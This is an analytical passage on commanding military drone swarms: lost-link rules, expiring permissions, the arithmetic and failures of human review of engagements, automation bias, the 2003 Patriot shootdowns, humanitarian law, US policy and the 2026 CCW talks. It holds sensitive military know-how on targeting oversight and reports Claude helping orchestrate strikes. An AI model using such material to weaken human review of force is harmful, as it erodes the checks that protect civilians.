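These limits apply even when no one is trying to interfere. Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's communications, navigation and sensors. Jamming, deceiving and locating each affect command differently.

Jamming makes it hard for a receiver to pick out a message from the noise. The link often loses speed and range before it fails, so a well-designed network drops video first and keeps the remaining capacity for orders and status reports. Jamming can also break a link in only one direction. If a drone can't receive but the control station can, the operator will see the drone moving on the map but won't be able to stop it.

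False navigation signals give a drone the wrong position, which can be worse than having no position because there is no sign of a fault. In the flooded town, suppose a drone's software places it 400 metres from its true position. The drone could fly over the hospital's closed zone while its own checks, its status messages and the operator's map all showed it outside.

A radio transmission can reveal where it came from, which endangers people more than machines because the operators are at the control station. They can reduce the danger by placing antennas away from themselves, moving often and transmitting less, but each of these makes it harder to supervise the drones.

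### Other ways to stay in touch or do without

| Method | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Radio silence | Fewer signals for an opponent to detect | The operator doesn't know where the drones are or what they have found |
| Fibre-optic cable | Live video that radio jamming cannot cut | The weight of the spool, limited range, and a cable that can snag or break |
| Satellite link | Contact beyond hills and the horizon | A heavier and dearer terminal, some delay, and dependence on the satellite's owner |
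| Navigation without satellites | Flight despite jammed or false position signals | Errors that build up, or a need for recognisable ground |

A force rarely needs to go completely silent. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* expects a force under attack to communicate in short, intermittent bursts and rely on shared intent between bursts. If a drone flying at 10 metres a second reports once a minute, its position on the map can be off by up to 600 metres. Lost-contact alarms also need to match the reporting schedule. With reports a minute apart, the seven-second limit in RISE would have marked every robot as out of contact most of the time.

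Some drones communicate through a fibre-optic cable that they unreel in flight. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025) mentions photographs of Ukrainian treetops littered with used cable, after both sides adopted fibre-optic links in response to jamming. A cable maintains the link to only one drone, so a hundred drones need a hundred cables and routes that keep them from tangling.

The delay on a satellite link depends on the orbit. Geostationary satellites are about 36,000 kilometres up, so an order takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the drone, and the operator sees the result another quarter of a second later. The delay hardly matters for an order to search an area, but it makes steering by hand difficult.

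To navigate without satellites, a drone can estimate its movement from onboard sensors, or compare what its camera sees with a map. The first method drifts. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, a drone may be 200 metres off after 10 kilometres. The second method can correct the drift, but snow, darkness or open water may leave few visible features to match. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says the drones in Ukraine's group supply flights keep their bearings under electronic warfare "thanks to secure communications". If their navigation depends on the communications link, losing it could cut off their orders and make their position uncertain at the same time.

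### Continue, wait, return or stop

Someone has to decide before take-off what each drone will do if it loses contact. There are four basic choices.

| Behaviour | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The task stays useful without new orders | The reason for the task may have gone |
| Wait | The gap is likely to be short, or the machine can park | A hovering drone drains its battery |
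| Return | The drone has something to report, or no useful work left | Jamming alone is enough to end the mission |
| Stop and land or park | Moving is more dangerous than staying put | The machine may block a road, come down in water or fall into enemy hands |

Most designs would combine these responses to a lost link with time limits. Suppose a search drone launches with 20 minutes of battery, loses contact six minutes from home, and must land with two minutes in reserve. It has 14 minutes left and needs eight to get home with that reserve, so it can hover for up to six. If it flies outward for two more minutes, it can hover for only two, because each minute outward also adds a minute to the return flight. A reasonable rule might be to continue for one minute, in case a building is merely blocking the signal, then fly back to the last place with a good link and wait there until the drone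 has just enough battery to get home with its reserve.

A rule that is sensible for one drone can cause trouble when a hundred follow it together. If jamming cuts off 60 drones and they all return at once, the launch area may be too small for them. Giving the drones different waiting times or separate landing sites would spread them out.

The program that applies these limits should be simpler than the one that plans the mission. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes an established design called Simplex, in which a monitor switches control to verified backup software when a system nears its safe limits. On a search drone, the mission software could replan freely, but it could not use the battery reserve or take the drone outside the search area.

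### DARPA's CODE trials

DARPA worked on letting aircraft continue a mission after links fail, in a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact with its operator fell back on its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). CODE's software was meant to let a team of aircraft share information and change the plan among themselves.

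DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander supervised them at first. When the testers degraded or cut communications, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan without live direction and, for long periods, without satellite navigation. They had to respond to simulated threats and objectives missing from the original plan.

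In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real Tigershark aircraft flew with up to 14 virtual ones over four runs. The Navy then took over the software. DARPA calls the demonstration a success but gives no figures for how many objectives the aircraft completed or how often they made bad decisions. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that were to use CODE in service. Because sharing information requires some communication, the aircraft could presumably still reach one another at least occasionally, so the trials are better evidence about a team that has lost contact with its operator than about a single aircraft that has lost all contact.

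### Why a recall may not arrive

A recall order may not reach the drones when it is needed, even though being able to send one may make a commander feel safe in launching them. Commanders usually want drones back because something unexpected has happened, and an opponent who caused it may also be jamming the link.

If each transmission of a recall order had a 50% chance of getting through, and failures were independent, ten transmissions would all fail only about once in a thousand times. But a drone behind a hill, or one whose receiver is being jammed, may miss all ten for the same reason.

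Even if drones acknowledge orders, an operator who sends a recall and hears nothing can't tell whether the drone missed the order or obeyed it and the reply was lost. Confirming the reply only moves the uncertainty to the last message. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link solves it. An officer who wants to clear helicopters into the area therefore can't assume the drones have left just because the operator sent a recall.

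Other drones can carry a recall order until they meet a drone that has lost contact. The operator may have sent that drone out again by then, so recalls need timestamps, as bids do in an asynchronous auction.

### Authority that expires

It is safer for permission to expire unless the operator renews it. The drone stores a time limit, a permitted area and a list of permitted actions, and it checks the time and area against its own clock and position. If the link fails, the commander can't extend the mission, but it still ends when the time limit is reached.

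Suppose a drone's permission to search a valley lasts ten minutes and the operator's software renews it every two. An outage of less than eight minutes doesn't interrupt the search. If the outage lasts longer, the drone stops searching between eight and ten minutes after the link fails. With a three-minute permission, it would stop after one to three minutes, which gives the commander tighter control but means even brief jamming can interrupt the search.

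The expiry time must allow for the journey out. If helicopters will use the valley from 14:20 and a drone needs four minutes to leave it, permission to search has to end by 14:16. Planners must also decide what the drone does after permission expires, because it can't just switch off its motors over a crowded street. Its clock should run independently of satellite signals, since false signals can give the wrong time as well as the wrong place. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, as it gains or loses about a second in 14 hours.

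American policy has a similar rule for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Without a link, it can only end the engagement. The policy's 2012 version also addressed lost communications directly, requiring designs that would prevent a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from choosing targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Neither version governs unarmed supply or search drones, though expiring permission suits them just as well. People who launch a weapon they can no longer contact also have legal duties beyond setting a time limit.

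### Old orders and new facts

Expiry limits how long an old order lasts, but the drone still needs something to act on in the meantime. Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, proposes giving it a version of commander's intent, which in Army doctrine tells subordinates the result to achieve and the key tasks that lead to it. The key tasks are the easiest part to translate for a machine. In Corbett's example, reconnaissance drones that lose contact switch to tasks stored before launch, visiting listed areas in order and looking for listed objects. A drone that finds one flies back towards the place where jamming cut the link, then on towards its operator, until it can report and receive new orders.

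Corbett wrote in July 2025 that the underlying techniques existed but that no single military system combined them. The rule also interrupts the search. If a drone finds something in the first of five areas and flies back to report it, the other four may go unvisited. For a minor finding, it would be better to search the remaining areas first, so someone has to decide beforehand which findings justify returning early.

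An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues more broadly for settling such matters early, because stopping an automated process to ask a person slows it down and gives that person few options, whereas building intent into the algorithm lets human choices limit every later decision. This argument is good when planners know what the drones will meet, but they may not. Fink and Westlake (2026) warn in *NATO Drones* that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor information, and autonomy can make the consequences of that information arrive faster. Fink and Westlake help develop such systems at the company Swarmer, so they have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this weakness.

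Stored tasks also leave out most of what makes intent useful to a human subordinate. Suppose three drones have the key task of checking three bridges for supply lorries, and they lose contact. Ten minutes later the commander learns that the supplies will come by boat instead. A lieutenant who reached the river and saw boats unloading would probably stop inspecting bridges and look for places where supplies could be landed. The drones will finish checking the bridges, because their list contains the tasks but not the reason for them. A programmer could add a rule about boats, but would have to anticipate that supplies might arrive that way.

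Information can expire, just as permission can. If the drones' map of closed zones is valid until 10:00, a drone still out of contact at 10:01 should no longer rely on it to show where the helicopters are landing. It could keep to a few routes that planners reserved for this purpose, or land at an agreed site.

When the link returns, the operator has a rush of work. If 30 drones reconnect at once and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, the last waits almost ten minutes. Software can shorten the queue by first comparing each drone's task list with the new plan and showing the operator only the drones whose old orders conflict with it.

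## How people keep authority over the use of force

An operator can usually correct a search drone's mistake by sending the drone back, but a strike cannot be undone, so a military has to settle beforehand which decisions a person will make. A person can exercise authority over the use of force at three points: when setting the mission and its limits, when approving an individual engagement (one use of force against one target), and when stopping an engagement.

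A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each action, and a "human on the loop" if a person watches and can stop the system from acting. The difference matters most when the operator is busy or the link is down, because without a response the first kind of system does nothing and the second goes ahead.

### Three points of judgement

When setting the mission, the commander decides what the machines are for, what they may use force against, where, and for how long. That requires knowing who else is in the area, how that could change before the mission ends, and how often the machines make mistakes in that terrain and weather. Setting the mission can take from minutes to days, and is usually the only stage when there is time to consult a lawyer or someone who knows the district. The commander is not really exercising judgement if the limits exclude nothing, or if the commander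 accepts default settings without knowing what they are.

A person approving an engagement needs to know what the object is, how old the sensor picture is, who is nearby and how the software reached its conclusion. Checking this may take only a few seconds for a missile approaching a ship on an empty sea, but many minutes for a building, because people may have entered since the last picture. Approval becomes a formality when the screen shows only the software's conclusion, or when refusing takes more work than agreeing. In 2024 the magazine *+972* interviewed Israeli intelligence officers and reported that some had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mostly checking that the person was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

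Stopping an engagement leaves a person the least time. They have to notice the problem, understand it and send an order that arrives before the system acts. Suppose supply drones signal each drop 30 seconds ahead and proceed unless the operator stops them. Checking the camera picture takes 10 seconds, and a stop order takes 5 seconds to arrive. The operator can easily check one drone in time. If six signal their drops together, the operator can check only two in time to stop them, and the other four drop their loads unchecked, even though the screen would still show a person supervising all six.

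### The approval arithmetic

Requiring approval for every action avoids unchecked drops but creates a queue. Suppose 100 drones are supplying the flooded town, and each sends two requests an hour to release a load or descend over an occupied street. If a proper review takes 60 seconds:

100 × 2 × 60 seconds = 12,000 seconds = 200 minutes of review per hour

Handling 200 minutes of review every hour takes at least four reviewers (200 ÷ 60 = 3.3), in addition to the people doing the routine supervision that fan-out measures. Each of the four would be busy 83% of the time. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length around the 60-second average, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 59 seconds before a review begins, and about one request in six waits more than two minutes. A fifth reviewer reduces the average wait to 12 seconds, and a sixth to about 3. Keeping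 five reviewers on duty day and night takes 15 people working eight-hour shifts, before allowing for days off.

| Change | Review time per hour | Minimum reviewers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people: six reviewers on duty | 200 minutes | 4, so two are spare | 18 people for round-the-clock cover |
| Fewer requests: one per drone per hour | 100 minutes | 2 | Software decides which cases people never see |
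| Shorter reviews: 20 seconds each | 67 minutes | 2 | Less chance of noticing that something is wrong |
| Broader advance permission, covering 80% of requests | 40 minutes | 1 | People permit most actions before seeing the place |

Some ways of reducing the number of requests have almost no downside. If five drones send requests about the same street, software can combine them into one. Sending people only the cases in which the software has low confidence is riskier, because nobody then sees the cases in which it has high confidence but is wrong.

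Shorter reviews are probably the most tempting option because they need no new staff or rules. Reviewers also tend to speed up without being told to when they see a queue growing. A commander who plans for 60-second reviews of 200 requests an hour but provides only three reviewers has in effect chosen reviews of at most 54 seconds, even if nobody takes a break (3 × 3,600 ÷ 200). If one reviewer is sick, the other two have at most 36 seconds for each request, and if two are sick, the last has at most 18 seconds.

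### What reviewers miss

People who have enough time to question a machine's recommendation may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some with only the instruments. The instruments were always right, and the aid was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

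*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested something closer to an engagement decision, with 558 people acting as drone operators. They saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark. They had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

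The volunteers were not soldiers and no one was in danger. They had also seen each picture for less than a second, so it was reasonable for them to doubt their own memory. But they had no good reason to trust the robot's memory more, and a reviewer looking at a blurred drone image may be just as unsure.

As people learn more about AI, their over-reliance on it can rise before levelling off. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make them worse at reviewing AI advice than no course at all.

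People also get worse at watching for rare events. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched pictures for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

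If one in a hundred of the supply drones' 200 hourly requests is wrong, reviewers receive two wrong requests an hour. At a miss rate of 30%, they would approve about 14 wrong requests a day, compared with about three at a miss rate of 7%. These rates come from a laboratory and would not carry over exactly, but they suggest that as better software makes wrong requests rarer, reviewers become more likely to miss each one that remains.

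### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to base. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

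A person approved that engagement, but the crew had little information besides the software's classification. The inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad and that training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for the crew to check with anyone who had a wider view of the air traffic.

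On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the missiles launched once the launchers were ready, so the officer's order in effect approved the launch.

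A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings along with nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

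### Testing the remedies

One proposed remedy is to show the reviewer how confident the software is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in a flight simulator with 30 pilots who had an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, the same software produces the confidence figure and the recommendation, so a system with criteria that fit both a missile and a descending Tornado could report high confidence while misidentifying the Tornado. It may help more to show the reviewer what would change the answer, such as the age of the picture or a second explanation that fits the same data.

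Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. If one reviewer misses 30% of wrong requests, two would together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if they always made the same mistakes. Either way, reviewing every request twice takes 400 minutes of work an hour, which requires at least seven people.

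A force can make the second check independent by giving the other reviewer data from a different sensor, or by having that reviewer record a judgement before seeing the software's. Recording a judgement first is not enough on its own. Holbrook's volunteers all chose before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed their choice when the robot's answer differed.

Audit logs record what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. They come too late to stop the action they record, but they can reveal that review is only a formality. A commander who finds that reviewers take a median of six seconds and approve 999 requests in a thousand has good reason to investigate. Another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall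 performance. If officers use the log mainly to find slow reviewers, reviewers could make more errors.

A unit can also insert requests it knows are wrong and count how many of them reviewers catch, as long as approving one cannot set off a real action. Inserting ten an hour would add only ten minutes of review time. It would also make wrong requests more common, which Wolfe's results suggest would help reviewers notice genuine mistakes.

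Limits on area and duration reduce what can go wrong when nobody is reviewing the systems' actions. Suppose a commander lets supply drones drop loads without further approval in fields that are empty when permission is given, and 30 people an hour then wander into each square kilometre. About 10 people would arrive during a ten-minute permission covering 2 square kilometres, compared with 600 during a one-hour permission covering 20. An expiry time, which the drones can enforce without a communications link, therefore limits how out of date the commander's information can become while the permission lasts, but it does not correct errors in the original information.

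### What humanitarian law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to military AI as it does to any other means of fighting. An explainer by the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the law's main rules as distinction, proportionality and precautions.

- **Distinction:** Attackers may direct force at combatants and military objectives, but not at civilians or civilian objects.
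- **Proportionality:** They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** They must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful or the harm would be excessive.

Software that recognises the shape of a lorry helps with only part of the first duty, since civilians drive lorries too. The second duty depends on what an attack would contribute to the commander's plan, which a sensor cannot detect. The duty to cancel is one reason it matters that people can stop an engagement. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about how long before an attack a person must make the judgement, and none of these duties sets a time.

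In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC proposes prohibiting only those autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) also asks states to restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

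That restriction exists because an object's status can change quickly. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A warship, by contrast, remains a military object. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, partly because wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected.

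According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with people supervising. The ICRC is concerned that forces are loosening those constraints just as swarms and AI-assisted targeting arrive.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) when the current wording came out that it bans no particular weapon. A programme has to pass one senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive both if the military need is urgent,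 according to SOFREP's *DoD on Killer AI Robots*.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The wording sensibly allows the level to differ between a ship defending itself against missiles and a drone over a town, but it could also allow a reviewer only six seconds to decide.

The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definition of operator-supervised weapons. An operator can override these weapons, but they "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop",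 which is true only if the phrase includes the person who switched the weapon on.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), holds commanders accountable at every level and requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition covers supervising and stopping a system, but not approving its actions beforehand. Since the directive's wording may now change every year, the 2023 text is best read as one version of the policy.

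Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the human-judgement requirement. The June order still treats the directive as policy to be updated, which suggests that the memo did not replace it. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He also asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

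A Senate defence bill would put more detail into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists requirements for human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected targets. These requirements apply to the machine and would not stop a commander from giving one operator 100 machines that all meet them, so the bill would also need to limit the operator's workload.

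### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disputed who may set limits on a mission. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement, as Human Rights Watch describes. After the company refused both this use and mass surveillance, the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

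The June presidential order then required agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The government must also know about and approve any material change to such a system. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

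The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier able to switch off a system during an operation would have power over the mission without answering for its result, and could leave soldiers without something they were relying on. But a company can also refuse a use before it delivers anything. That endangers no mission under way, and the company may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable. The order's phrase "prevent use of" seems broad enough to cover both switching off a system and refusing a use in advance. If suppliers cannot set limits, the government's own rules must set them all, so the vagueness of "appropriate" in those rules matters more.

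A ban on weapons with "no human involvement" would also leave open how much involvement is enough. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. A single reviewer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each attack, while a staff of fifty dividing the work could have spent over an hour on each. Both arrangements would have a human in the loop, but only the larger staff would have much time for independent checking.

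NOTUS also reports that the United States mistakenly hit an Iranian girls' school in the first days of that war. US data labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. A reviewer who saw only that label would have had no reason to refuse the strike, however long the review lasted.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted possible rules. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Because this description covers combinations, a group of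 drones and the software that directs them could count as one system.

The measures in the group's 2026 draft included a way to deactivate the weapon and an assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both. Under a rule like the second, drones could still redistribute tasks from a list a person had set, as in the auctions described earlier, but they could not add a new kind of target they came across.

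The group negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) reported that one rights group thought states had weakened the definition and the protective measures. Turkey said for the record that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon at every phase, according to a second United Nations transcript.

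The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing "an international instrument", and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so one state can block them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

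*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a partisan but detailed account of the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

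Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state propose a new protocol in writing. A conference follows if a majority of the parties agree, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts that majority at 65 or more. The count of 98 states open to negotiations suggests that this is possible, although some of them might not vote to start negotiations without the United States and Russia. The treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

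### Approving each engagement or limiting the mission

People who want a person to approve each engagement argue mainly that facts change quickly. A commander who sets limits at nine o'clock cannot know that a bus will be carrying civilians again by ten. Approving each engagement brings the judgement closer to the event and identifies somebody who looked at that case and agreed. It also fails safely, because no engagement takes place if the communications link is lost.

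Supporters of relying on mission limits argue that requiring a person to approve each attack has weaknesses. Jamming may cut the link, an incoming missile may arrive before anyone can finish a review, and reviewers with 200 requests an hour may approve nearly all of them. A commander setting limits has more time, information and advice. On this view, a commander who carefully decides to allow force only against warships in a closed stretch of sea for 30 minutes exercises better judgement than a tired reviewer who looks at each ship for six seconds.

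Supporters of approval can answer that a force with overloaded reviewers should send fewer machines or hire more reviewers, because a force that cannot review its engagements properly has fielded more machines than it can command. They can also point out that limits tend to widen, because once a force has the weapons but no longer has the reviewers, extending the area is easier than rebuilding the staff. Supporters of limits would reply that approval can weaken too, as reviews get shorter, and that a log of thousands of approvals may spread responsibility so thinly that it falls on the most junior person in the chain.

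Both sides are right about different situations. The right approach depends mostly on whether the facts behind a permission could change before the machine acts on it. The situation changes slowly for warships in a closed area, so limits can provide most of the control, with a person watching in case they turn out to be wrong. In a town, people move about and a building's use can change within an hour. Even a permission given ten minutes ago may be out of date, so a person needs to review each case using fresh, independent information. The ICRC's proposals roughly follow this division, since they rely on limits for objects that stay military and rule out autonomous attacks on people.

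Sometimes the facts change quickly and the link is too poor, or the reviewers too few, for proper approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole software-run chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. A force would then have to test the number of reviewers, the age of their data and the time they have as part of that system. If reviewers in a test catch only half of the wrong requests when 100 machines are operating, the commander can try again with 30. If they still miss too many, the commander can only use machines that cannot apply force, or send none.

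## How units and authority are organised

Even when a force knows how many machines one person can direct, it still has to choose how to organise them. A force with 1,000 supply drones could put one operator in charge of them all, if the drones rarely needed individual help. It could also give each operator a fixed share of the drones and have supervisors oversee the operators, or let a team of operators help any drone that needs it. These designs differ in how many people they need and in how much goes wrong when one person falls ill or makes a mistake.

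### A thousand machines, two hierarchies

Span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, that one person directs. With a span of 10 at every level, 1,000 drones need 100 operators, the operators need 10 supervisors, and the supervisors need 1 commander. If each operator can direct 100 drones, 10 operators are enough, and the commander can direct them without supervisors.

| | 10 drones per operator | 100 drones per operator |
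|---|---|---|
| People on duty | 111 | 11 |
| People who pass on the commander's order | 2 (supervisor, then operator) | 1 (operator) |
| Drones left without an operator if one drops out | 10 (1% of the fleet) | 100 (10%) |
| Other operators who can take them over | 99 | 9 |

The flatter form needs 100 fewer people on every shift and passes orders on faster. If each person needs three minutes to understand an order and adapt it, a change of plan reaches the drones after three minutes instead of six.

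The percentage saving is smaller when the support crew is included. Suppose that launching, charging and repairing take one person for every 15 machines, roughly the ratio for the 174 robots at Fort Campbell. Either form of organisation then needs another 67 people, so the total falls from 178 to 78, a cut of 56%, compared with 90% without the support crew.

Suppose one operator collapses. If each operator controls 10 drones, ten colleagues can take over one each. If each controls about 100 and only nine colleagues remain, they have to take over about 11 each. If it takes 30 seconds to learn what a drone is doing, the ten colleagues need half a minute, while the nine need about five and a half minutes, during which they neglect their own drones. Taking over whole groups would be quicker, provided the software can summarise what each group is doing. A spare operator would also help, but adding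 one increases staffing by 1% in a team of 100 and by 10% in a team of 10.

Giving each operator more drones can make mistakes rarer but larger. Suppose a force has 1,000 drones, and each operator sends all of theirs to the wrong valley once every 100 hours. With 100 operators, this happens once an hour on average and affects 10 drones. With 10 operators, it happens once every ten hours and affects 100. Both average 10 misdirected drones an hour. The difference may not matter to a unit moving routine supplies. A search that has to finish before dark, however, can probably absorb the loss of 10 drones but not 100.

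The taller form also has supervisors, and a supervisor's mistake can misdirect 100 drones. If supervisors err as often as operators, they add one such mistake every ten hours and double the average number of misdirected drones. Judged by mistakes alone, the extra layer is therefore worth having only if supervisors and operators catch each other's errors. A supervisor may notice one group heading the wrong way, and any of ten operators may question a supervisor's odd order. The comparison also assumes that someone with 100 drones makes no more mistakes than someone with 10, which favours the flatter form.

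### Mission command with machines

In mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to choose how. Western armies favour it because the person at the scene often knows more than headquarters, and can carry on when the radio fails. US Army doctrine lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

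Several principles of mission command have a rough equivalent in machines. An order to survey a district leaves the method open, as a mission order should. Testers can measure a machine's competence. The chemical-plant system built by Chen and colleagues even showed some initiative. When its drone could not find a metal mesh, the system switched to a plan that used water to reach the same goal.

The analogy does not extend to shared understanding. The drones in the earlier example had their tasks but not the reason for them, so they went on checking bridges after the supplies had started moving by boat.

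A language model might do better if it were given the purpose and could recognise the boats, but it might also infer a purpose the commander never had. Armies guard against this in people with the backbrief, in which subordinates explain before a mission how they intend to carry it out. An operator could do something similar by asking the software what it would do if a bridge had collapsed, or if boats appeared on the river. But good answers are weaker evidence from software than from a lieutenant, because the program that answers may not be the one that directs the drones.

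Trust in autonomous systems is also harder to build. A commander comes to trust a lieutenant over months of working together and expects roughly the same person next week, but a software update can change how a thousand drones behave overnight.

For now, it seems best to use mission command at every level where there are people, and to give machines tasks with limits. The operator knows why the bridges matter, and the drones' instructions specify which ones to check, by when, and where they may not fly. The flatter hierarchy therefore has a disadvantage that the table doesn't show, because fewer people know the purpose and might notice that an order no longer serves it. There are 10 such people below the commander with the larger span, compared with 110 with the smaller span.

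### When the general can watch

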